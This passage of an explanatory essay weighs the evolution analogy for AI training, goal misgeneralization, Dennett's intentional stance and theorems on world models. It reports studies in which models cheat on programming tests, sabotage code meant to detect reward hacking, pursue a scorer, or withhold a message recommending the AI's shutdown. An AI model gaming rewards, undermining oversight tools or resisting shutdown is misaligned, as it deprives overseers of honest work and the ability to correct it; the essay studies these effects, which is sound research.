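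A toy example shows how this can happen without any change in what someone wants. Suppose a forager always eats the tastiest food available. Roots score 2 for taste and 3 for nourishment, fruit scores 5 for both, and roast rabbit scores 6 for both. The forager chooses rabbit every time, and so would someone who cared only about nourishment, so an observer could not tell the two apart by their meals. If doughnuts become available, scoring 9 for taste and 1 for nourishment, the forager switches from the most nourishing food to the least.

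The fifth step is only that training may have this result. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something much stronger, that a very capable AI built by present methods almost certainly would not want what its developers intended. One example is enough to show that a result is possible, but showing that it is likely takes much more. Many disagreements about the evolution argument arise because people don't specify which of these two conclusions they are arguing about.

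### Objections to the comparison

Some critics argue that human evolution is too unlike training to be good evidence about trained systems. If they are right, the argument from evolution loses its support, but its conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

The most developed version of this objection starts from the fact that evolution changes genomes, whereas training changes a network's parameters directly. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that once we know a person's inborn reward system, way of learning and surroundings, we can learn nothing more about their values from evolution. He therefore thinks that learning during a human life is a better analogy for training than evolution is.

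Steven Byrnes offers a similar alternative in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, childhood learning to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained system. Engineers take the place of evolution. He says that the evolution analogy would hold only if three things were true of AGI:

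- An automatic search finds the algorithm that does the thinking.
- The search does most of the design work, so people don't know how the result operates.
- The result can think without the search still running.

Byrnes expected at least one of these to be false because he thought engineers would design the crucial learning algorithm themselves. Today's leading language models fit all three fairly well. Gradient descent produces most of what they do, researchers understand only parts of it, and the models' parameters usually stay fixed while they answer. Researchers dispute whether such models will lead to AGI, but the analogy fits them better than it fits the systems Byrnes had in mind.

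Evolution could also be the better comparison for future systems that learn new ways of learning, as Charlie Steiner suggests in an answer to CuriousApe11.

But replacing evolution with human learning does not remove the possibility that worried Hubinger and colleagues. Most people would refuse to press a button that maximally stimulated their brain's reward system if it also killed a family member. Pope accepts that people do not simply pursue whatever activates their reward system, but he finds human learning more reassuring than evolution because people's values tend to be understandably connected to what they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a world without them.

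#### Could evolution have produced people who pursue fitness?

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that evolution's failure to make people care about fitness is uninformative because success was impossible. Success would have required a genome that made adults reliably want something very abstract, whatever their upbringing. Pope similarly argues that selection had no differences to work on, because no early human had the concept of genetic fitness and so none cared about it more than the others did. In the Price equation, a trait that does not vary has zero covariance with fitness.

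Hubinger and colleagues noticed part of this difficulty themselves. Early humans' senses gave them plenty of information about food and pain but none about DNA. A language model is in a better position because it can read detailed descriptions of what its developers want.

This is a good reason not to treat evolution's result as an estimate of how often training will fail. But training may still fail, because a system can understand a goal without pursuing it, just as biologists understand genetic fitness and still use contraception.

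#### Whether humans are a failure by evolution's standard

Premise 3 assumes that evolution failed to get what it selected for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also disputes this, arguing that there are now billions of humans and most want people like themselves to go on existing. The essay suggests that the drives that distract people from having children may also have produced industrial civilisation, which allowed the population to grow enormously. A species with a stronger urge to reproduce might have ended up with a smaller population.

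It also criticises the claim that people want to pass on some of their traits but don't care about their genes. Selection favours inherited traits, not the DNA molecule itself. An animal that put extra copies of its genome in every cell would leave more DNA but wouldn't be fitter.

The point about traits is correct, but population size is a poor measure of success. Selection compares individuals in the same population, and it can favour a type that makes the whole population worse off, as with the free-riding bacteria. The size of the human population therefore does not show how well people do by the measure in premise 1. To judge that, we have to compare what they do with what they could do. If a couple and their descendants have two children each, the couple will have 8 great-grandchildren. If they could have raised six each, the couple could have had 216.

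One reader of the essay commented that humans reproduce far better than chance but far less than they could, and that whether to call this success is a matter of interpretation. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by setting the standard beforehand. Humans have so far met the standard of surviving and spreading as a species, but most people in rich countries fall far short of leaving as many descendants as possible.

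#### How much one case can support

Human-level intelligence has evolved once, as far as anyone knows. Someone with no prior opinion might count that case as one failure and no successes, then add one to each count, as the generalising predictor of coloured balls does. This gives a probability of 2/3 that the next attempt will fail. The calculation assumes that evolution and training are draws from the same urn, which the critics dispute.

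*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on the analogy with evolution to estimating a war's casualties from those of past wars, which is reasonable before the war begins but absurd once there are reports from the battlefield. The essay argues that such a broad analogy might have been part of a sensible forecast in 2005, but that researchers can now study trained systems themselves.

Pope was equally firm in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), although he was writing more about abilities than values. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities would suddenly grow much faster than training had been increasing them, as human abilities did once culture took over from genetic change. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard is too strict. If we ignored a past case whenever we understood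 its mechanism and that mechanism did not carry over directly to AI, we would have to discard most arguments from past cases.

A fair test of the analogy is whether it has predicted anything else. One contribution to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists several similarities between species and neural networks. Species can become so specialised that they do badly elsewhere, much as networks can fit their training examples too closely. Species lose structures that a new environment makes useless, and networks trained on a second task often lose their ability at the first. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria do worse than ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics, and networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs generally do worse on ordinary inputs.

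One objection to comparing evolution with gradient descent is that people noticed most of the similarities after the fact, whereas ideas about the brain helped researchers design new kinds of network, including the convolutional networks that process images. Evolution and gradient descent also favour different kinds of solution. A small mutation can set off a long chain of events in a developing body, but the usual network architectures favour computations with few consecutive steps. The analogy with evolution may still help people think of things that could go wrong, but an experiment on a trained system should count for more when it bears on the same question.

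### Objections to the conclusion

Other critics give positive reasons to expect that training will produce roughly what developers want. These objections challenge the stronger conclusion, that failure is likely.

#### Breeding dogs, cows and hens

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the present range of human behaviour. If friendly and intelligent people ran the breeding programme carefully, he found it plausible that it would break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

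In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, an optimist points to loyal dogs and meaty livestock as successes of selective breeding, and a pessimist replies with two failures. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate one another's larvae instead of insects that bred less. When breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

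The hens failed for a different reason from people who use contraception. Their environment had not changed, and they did well by the breeders' measure, but that measure left out the harm they did to other hens. Their failure is therefore an example of the objective gap, not mismatch. A careful breeder can correct this kind of failure. In 1996 William Muir reported on an experiment that selected whole cages of related hens by their joint performance. Within a few generations, yearly deaths had fallen from 68 to about 9 per cent, and eggs per hen had risen from 91 to 237.

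Breeding therefore supports moderate optimism. People who choose the measure and the environment can often get the behaviour they want, particularly if they check the results and try again. The analogy offers little guidance about a system that becomes more capable than the people correcting it, since no breeder has worked with animals like that. Christiano's estimate of where breeding would stop working and the pessimists' expectation that it would fail early are both judgements about this unobserved case.

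#### More detailed feedback

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* also argues that evolution had very little information to work with. Selection depends on how many descendants an organism leaves, and that number does not indicate which of its actions helped. Next-word prediction gives feedback on every word, so a network has much less room to develop strange drives that happen to produce the right results.

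Detailed feedback rules out many alternatives, but it can't distinguish between rules that agree on every training example. If every photograph of a husky has snow behind it, more photographs like these won't show whether a system has learned to recognize huskies or snow. The pessimist adds that developers follow next-word prediction with reinforcement learning, in which a whole response may receive only one score. The optimist answers that this later stage makes relatively small changes to a system that has already learned to imitate people. That answer becomes weaker as developers do more reinforcement learning.

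Another problem in the dialogue is how to describe what a process selected for. If a farmer lets only the best milkers breed, we could say the cows were selected for reproductive fitness, but we normally say they were selected for milk. Similarly, we could say that nature selected our ancestors for finding food, mating, making allies and avoiding disease. People still care about all of these, so on this description evolution produced what it selected for.

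An assessor who picks the description after seeing the result can be criticised in the same way as one who picks the payoff after seeing the behaviour. The optimist avoids this criticism by claiming that aliens could have predicted that humans with advanced technology would care about sex and sugar instead of gene frequencies. Nobody can test that claim now, but researchers can make and check such predictions for neural networks.

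#### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to assume that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. The update rule of REINFORCE, the method that Brennan and colleagues used, shows why:

Δθ = η·R·∇log π(a | s)

Here θ is the list of parameters, η is the learning rate, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, and R, the reward, sets how far the parameters move in that direction, so reward strengthens whatever produced the action. The network does not need to receive R as an input or represent it.

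Suppose a robot earns 1 point for sorting rubbish and would earn 100 for pressing a button on its own reward counter. At the start, the chance that it presses the button is one in a million per trial, so over 1,000 trials there is only about a 0.1 per cent chance that it ever does so. If it never presses the button, the 100 points have no effect on training, and each point for sorting makes pressing the button even less likely. Training then strengthens sorting, even though pressing the button would earn more.

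Turner argues against the claim that a system will pursue reward because training rewarded it. His argument supports the fifth step of the evolution argument, since it is another explanation of how a system trained by one measure may end up pursuing something else. Turner and Yudkowsky can agree on that and still disagree about whether what the system pursues instead will be bad.

The example also depends on the robot's ignorance. A language model trained on text about reward counters might try the button early on, and the formula would then strongly reinforce pressing it. The argument is also weaker for a system that learns to predict its reward and plans by comparing those predictions.

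### A coin in a different place

The possibility in step 5 does not depend on an analogy. In his reply to CuriousApe11, Byrnes says that people who dislike the evolution example can use others to show that a system trained on a reward need not have the goal of maximising it. A comment on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same point without any example, by noting that a low loss does not show how the system achieves it. When two rules fit the training data equally well, as with the huskies in the snow, which one the network learns depends on other things, such as the architecture and the starting parameters.

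Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained a network on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin in random places. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

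The result is more interesting because the network kept its skills and used them to get to the wrong place. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had earned identical rewards throughout training, so the network's perfect record on the training levels was no evidence for one rule over the other.

When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the network ran past it much less often. Even 2 per cent made a clear difference. In those levels the two rules no longer earned the same reward, so gradient descent could favour the intended one.

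Another of their games resembles the story about sugar. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the network kept collecting keys it could not use.

These experiments used small networks, and the researchers deliberately built the coincidence into the training levels. The results show that a network can carry a skill into a new environment and use it for something its training never distinguished from the intended aim, but not how often this happens by accident. They also don't show that the network wanted to reach the right-hand end, since a fixed habit of moving right would look much the same.

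### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

More recent experiments concern language models, whose behaviour can change in ways that are harder to foresee. For *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, doing so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of them.

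The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not develop the wider problem. It had learned to produce the same code, but as an honest answer to a reasonable request.

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues investigated reward hacking, which is earning a high reward by a trick that defeats the purpose of the task. They proceeded as follows:

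1. They continued a model's next-word training on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that normally means success.
2. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks that they knew these tricks could defeat.
3. They tested the model for other kinds of misconduct, which the training had never rewarded.

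The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its misconduct rose sharply on all the tests. It cooperated with imaginary criminals and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but much of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

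The framing of the training tasks made a large difference. In some runs the researchers used what they call inoculation prompting, adding a line to the instructions that said cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help them understand their training environments. The model still cheated in over 99 per cent of cases, but the other misconduct was 75 to 90 per cent lower. They attribute this to the text from which the model first learned, where cheating goes along with other bad behaviour. In their account, learning to cheat against the rules also strengthens the other bad behaviour, but this connection is much weaker when the instructions permit cheating.

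In October 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues isolated the effect of framing in a simpler experiment. They trained a model on responses written in Spanish and in all capital letters, with an instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still used capital letters but answered in English. Because the instruction already got it to speak Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to speak Spanish by default.

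These results count against predicting a model's behaviour from its reward alone. The tasks and scoring were the same with and without the extra line, and the model learned to cheat either way, yet its behaviour outside those tasks was very different. This fits Turner's description of reward as something that strengthens whatever produced an action, because the same action can have different causes. The results also give some support to both sides of the dispute about evolution. Rewarding one behaviour produced several others that nobody had asked for, as the pessimists would expect, but the researchers prevented most of them by adding the line, as a careful breeder would hope to do.

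Anthropic's researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked, so we cannot infer from the study how common such effects are in ordinary training. Their experiment is still much closer to present AI systems than the human taste for sugar is, and other researchers can vary one part of it at a time.

An incident outside such an experiment is harder to interpret. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents involved in a cyberattack during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked. This does not show that their training had selected for an interest in scorers. Testing that would require training similar agents with different scoring and seeing whether the interest still appeared.

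## What can be inferred about beliefs and goals from good design

Saying that agents were interested in a scorer explains their behaviour by what they wanted to know. People explain each other's behaviour this way all the time, and that of machines too. Daniel Dennett's account of when this is justified depends on good design.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In his 1971 essay *Intentional Systems*, Dennett asked how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. One way, which he called the physical stance, is to trace the currents through its circuits using the laws of physics. This would work even for a broken machine, but nobody could finish the calculation before the game ended. From the design stance, the opponent reads the program and predicts that the computer will do what its designers built it to do. This is much quicker, but it fails if a chip has burnt out.

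From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores both the circuits and the program and treats the computer as a rational player. Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), describes the method roughly as follows:

1. Work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and its purpose.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

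A chess computer should know where the pieces are and should want to win, so it will probably take a queen that its opponent leaves undefended. This prediction requires no knowledge of computing, but it does depend on the program being good. If a bug hides one corner of the board, the computer may ignore a queen there. The design stance assumes that the machine works as designed, and the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good.

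Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the movements of every particle on Earth, to show how much the method can achieve. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to reach the same prediction, and cannot see how the human did it so easily.

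Dennett thinks that beliefs correspond to real patterns in behaviour, but that an observer can detect these patterns only by adopting the intentional stance. His view falls between two others. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, a plain fact about what is inside a person. On the other, it is more like having talent, which depends partly on who is judging. He doesn't want his view to let us attribute beliefs too easily. If we said that a lectern believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there, we would correctly predict that it won't move, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs to it.

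### Stich's objection and Dennett's reply

In 1981 the philosopher Stephen Stich objected that nobody is as rational as Dennett's method requires, and that assuming otherwise hides the mistakes we most need to explain. His example is a boy selling lemonade at 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him 25 cents, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The obvious explanation is that he got the subtraction wrong, and we expect him to be embarrassed when the customer points it out. An interpreter who insisted that the boy was rational could instead suppose that he believes the price is 14 cents, or that the coin is worth 23.

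Stich also doubted that natural selection would always favour true beliefs, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that 5 per cent of a kind of berry are poisonous, that missing a meal reduces an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and that eating a poisonous berry reduces it by 100. Eating a berry then reduces fitness by 5 units on average, so selection favours animals that avoid all of them, although most are harmless. An observer might conclude that these animals falsely believe every berry is poisonous.

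In *The evolution of misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) distinguish false beliefs that come from a breakdown, such as delusions, from those that arise while the mind is working normally. They do not count a merely cautious policy as a false belief, so an animal that avoids harmless berries may be acting cautiously without believing they are poisonous. The animal can then still count as rational, but the example also shows how hard it is to infer beliefs from behaviour when one kind of error does more harm than another.

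In *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett replied to Stich that an interpreter starts by assuming ideal rationality and lowers that standard as the evidence requires, without claiming that people are perfectly rational. Bounded optimality makes a similar adjustment when it replaces the best act with the best program for a given machine. When someone makes an outright mistake, Dennett thought there might be no exact answer to what they believed at that moment. The interpreter must then return to the design stance and ask, for example, how the person does sums.

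This is a reasonable account of how we understand each other, but if the intentional stance stops working where the system makes mistakes, an assessor cannot use it to predict where those mistakes will be. An interpreter who lowers the ideal after every failure is doing the same thing as a modeller who keeps revising the constraints until the behaviour counts as optimal.

Stich suggested that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves rather than with an ideal. That works well for the boy, since most of us have made the same kind of mistake, but badly for language models. GPT-4 was far worse at counting 29 letters than 30, which no person would expect from their own experience. McCoy and colleagues explained this from the design stance, by looking at what training had rewarded.

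### An invented citation from two stances

Suppose a user asks a language model for a source on the history of bus timetables in Ghent. The model names an article in a real journal, with a plausible date and authors, but no such article exists.

From the design stance, we can predict a model's invented citations better if we treat the training process as the designer, rather than the developers. The developers wanted accurate answers, so we would have expected their design to give a real source or admit that it had none. Scholarly text repeats the form of a citation constantly, but most individual articles are rarely mentioned. A next-word predictor should therefore get the form right and make up the details, as with birthdays, and grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" would not discourage this. If this explanation is right, we should see more invented citations on obscure topics,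 and fewer if graders penalise errors.

From the intentional stance, there are at least two explanations:

- The model believes that the article exists and wants to help.
- The model knows it has no source and wants to seem helpful.

A settled false belief or a bluff would make the answer rational, as with the supposed beliefs about the price of lemonade, so we need further evidence to choose between them. If the model has a settled belief in the article, it should name the same authors when asked about it in a new conversation. In 2023 Ayush Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked language models, in separate sessions, who had written the references the models had produced. The answers tended to agree for real references and to vary for invented ones. This counts against a settled false belief but does not rule out bluffing, since a bluffing model with no memory of earlier conversations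 would also have to make up new names each time.

The experiment also raises the question of what we are treating as the agent. Within one conversation, a model may defend its article consistently, and a user can predict this quite well by assuming that it believes in the article. That assumption may fail in a new conversation. Anyone who attributes a belief to "the model" should therefore check it across conversations, though that check isn't needed just to predict what the chatbot will say next in the same conversation.

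The design stance is better for predicting which questions will produce invented citations, and it suggests how developers could prevent them. The intentional stance is more convenient for predicting what happens next in the conversation. For example, if the user points out that the journal did not exist in the year given, the model will probably apologise and offer a correction.

### Deriving a causal model from good decisions

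Dennett's method assumes good design and infers beliefs from it. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that a system that performs well must contain information about its environment. An early attempt was Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Its theorem is weaker than the title suggests, because a regulator that does the same thing in every situation could satisfy it.

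Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a stronger result. They assume the following:

- Causes and effects link the variables in the environment, and the agent's decision does not alter the variables that determine its payoff.
- No single decision is best whatever the environment is like.
- The experimenter knows the payoff.
- The experimenter can change any of the variables, or mix several changes at random, and tell the agent what has changed. The agent then decides well without retraining.

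Under these assumptions, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among all the variables that affect its payoff. The only exceptions are environments in which the numbers happen to balance exactly.

The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a hospital's system decides each evening whether to book a patient's discharge for the next morning. A booking earns 1 point if the patient has recovered by then and loses 2 points if not, and making no booking earns nothing. An experimenter wants to know r, the chance of recovery if the ward gives the patient a certain tonic, but she can observe only the system's decisions. She tells the system that with probability q the ward will give everyone the tonic, and that otherwise something will prevent anyone from recovering. The average value of a booking is then

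q(r − 2(1 − r)) − 2(1 − q) = 3qr − 2

An ideal system books the discharge when this is above zero, so its decision changes at q = 2/(3r). If the experimenter gradually raises q and the system starts booking discharges at q = 0.83, r must be 0.8. She can repeat the procedure for patients who don't take the tonic, this time mixing in a change that makes everyone recover. If this gives a recovery probability of 0.3, the tonic must be a cause of recovery.

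We can still estimate r if the agent is imperfect. If the agent can fall short of the best decision by up to 0.1 points per patient, the switch can come anywhere between about q = 0.79 and q = 0.88, and the estimate of r will be between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt show more generally that for small shortfalls, the error in such estimates grows in proportion to the shortfall, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after any of these changes.

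### Why success in one environment is not enough

Suppose the hospital's records show that half the patients had the tonic, and that 80 per cent of those recovered, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The tonic may help patients recover, or it may do nothing and the nurses may tend to give it to patients who are already recovering.

| | The tonic causes recovery | Recovery leads nurses to give the tonic |
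|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who had the tonic | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among patients who did not | 30% | 30% |
| Recovery if everyone must have the tonic | 80% | 55% |
| Best decision if everyone must have it | Book everyone | Book nobody |

While the hospital keeps its old routine, the best policy is to book a discharge for the patients who had the tonic, whether or not the tonic works. A system that follows this rule has a perfect record and needs no beliefs about cause and effect. Its record becomes uninformative once the hospital gives everyone the tonic. Booking a discharge for everyone then earns 0.4 points per patient if the tonic works and loses 0.35 if it does not. CoinRun had the same structure, since the coin was always at the right-hand end in training.

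As with the photographs of huskies in snow, more data of the same kind would not help. The system needs another source of information, such as an experiment or an account of how nurses decide. The theorem shows that a system without a causal model cannot do well after all of the changes, not that training on a large archive will produce such a model.

No ordinary benchmark tests nearly all the changes the theorem requires. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned part of the causal model, which seems plausible, but the theorem doesn't show which part. The hospital example also depends on the system's bookings not affecting recovery, whereas an agent that plays a game or runs a business constantly alters its environment. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, extends the result to such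 cases.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

A second theorem covers agents whose actions do change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal, not the environment. The environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. The agent accepts goals made of several steps in order, and goals of the form "do this or do that". For every such goal with up to n steps, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

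Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. Richens and colleagues prove that an experimenter can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

An experimenter can estimate an action's chance of success by making the agent bet on it. Suppose a robot tries to push a trolley up a ramp ten times. The experimenter gives it the goal of getting the trolley to the top either at most r times or more than r times, and the robot chooses which to aim for. Each option requires a different first move, so she can see which one it chose. If pushing works 70 per cent of the time, an ideal robot chooses "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. From a switch at 7, the experimenter can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, she could narrow it down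 to a range of about 0.01.

For a robot that may fall short of the ideal, the formula gives the largest possible error. If P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 for goals with 10 steps and 0.07 for goals with 100. A robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 1,000 steps must still encode P to within 0.07.

Agents that pursue only immediate results need to know less about their environment. If the robot's goal is to get the trolley to the top with its next action, it only has to know that pushing is the best option, and it will push whether this works 70 or 90 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing about the exact probabilities. A high score on a single-step benchmark therefore cannot show that a system has a world model.

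They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with the situations a language model encounters.

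"Contain" in the paper's title means that the agent's choices encode the information. A taxi driver who always picks the faster of two routes reveals how long each journey takes, even if she has never thought about it in minutes. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan, or that it knows anything in a deeper sense. If a belief is whatever information best explains good choices, as Dennett might say, the theorem comes close to being about beliefs. Someone who thinks beliefs are particular states inside a system would also need to look inside it.

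Neither theorem can be used to find out what an agent wants, because in both the experimenter already knows the payoff or goal and uses it to interpret the choices. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers who know two of the environment, the goal and the behaviour can try to work out the third. If they know only the behaviour, they face the same problem as in the chess example, where the father who loses may be playing badly or trying to lose.

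### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure in 2024. By this measure, a system is more goal-directed towards a supposed goal the better that goal predicts its behaviour. But an agent may miss a goal because it lacks the ability, so in 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities should allow. If a model can do each of five steps correctly 95 per cent of the time, it should complete about 77 per cent of tasks that need all five. If it completes only 40 per cent, lack of ability at the separate steps does not explain the shortfall.

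In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. They used an algorithm to find the best routes and checked whether each move was on one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the map, or swapped the start and the goal, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

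They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always collected the key and reached the goal. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

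An observer could say that the model wanted the key, or wrongly believed it would need the key later. A design-stance explanation is that keys are nearly always useful in the games and stories people write about, so a model trained on such text might tend to collect them. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It shows that "wants to reach the goal" predicts most but not all of the model's behavior.

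Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. They found a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. Researchers can therefore judge a move by the agent's own information and tell a mistake about the grid from a failure to pursue the goal, which they could not do from behaviour alone. For example, if the map shows the goal to the left when it is really to the right, a step to the left is still a sensible way to pursue the goal.

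The intentional stance is most worrying when it predicts misconduct. An agent that rationally pursues aims its developers would reject should misbehave more when misconduct would work, and less when somebody is watching. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how far such strategic considerations explain what models do. The researchers placed 23 language models in 11 simulated situations that offered a chance to do something people would disapprove of, such as holding back a message that recommended shutting the AI down. They varied strategic features, such as whether the AI was under threat or its action could succeed, independently of other features, such as the date or instructions about how to reason.

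Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the unsanctioned behaviour. This balance showed no clear trend as models became more capable. Some evidence suggested that more capable models respond more to conflicts between their goals and people's, but models varied a lot.

These results suggest that misconduct in such tests is neither all calculated nor all noise. But the division between strategic and non-strategic features does not correspond exactly to the one between rational and irrational influences. The non-strategic features included direct instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, and an agent that wanted to follow instructions would have good reason to respond to those. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their classification involved judgement. They also had to adjust the situations to produce enough misconduct to study. To limit the resulting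 bias, they tested the adjustments on random combinations of features and models instead of on the combination most likely to produce misconduct.

### Results, history or neither

Both theorems draw conclusions from how well an agent performs, whatever its history. If a perfect replica of a general agent formed by chance in a swamp, its choices would encode the same probabilities as the original's. But the agent must perform well across many changes in its environment or many goals, so a high average score on familiar tasks is not enough to apply either theorem.

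Claims about why a system has a feature depend on the history that shaped it, and so do claims about its goals in Butlin's sense. History is also the only evidence about a model that developers have trained but not yet run. They can use the design stance to predict that the model will invent citations on obscure topics. But to infer from the same history that it will have the beliefs and goals it ought to have, they also need reason to think that training succeeded.

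A system can be described as wanting something regardless of who designed it or how well it performs. A weak chess program that loses to beginners still protects its king and takes undefended pieces, and an opponent can often predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win. The opponent's evidence is a record of correct predictions. Similarly, a researcher can decode a map from a network's activity even if the network never reaches its goal. But a record of correct predictions supports further predictions only in similar situations. A thousand games of chess would not justify predicting that the program would resist an engineer who tried to switch it off.
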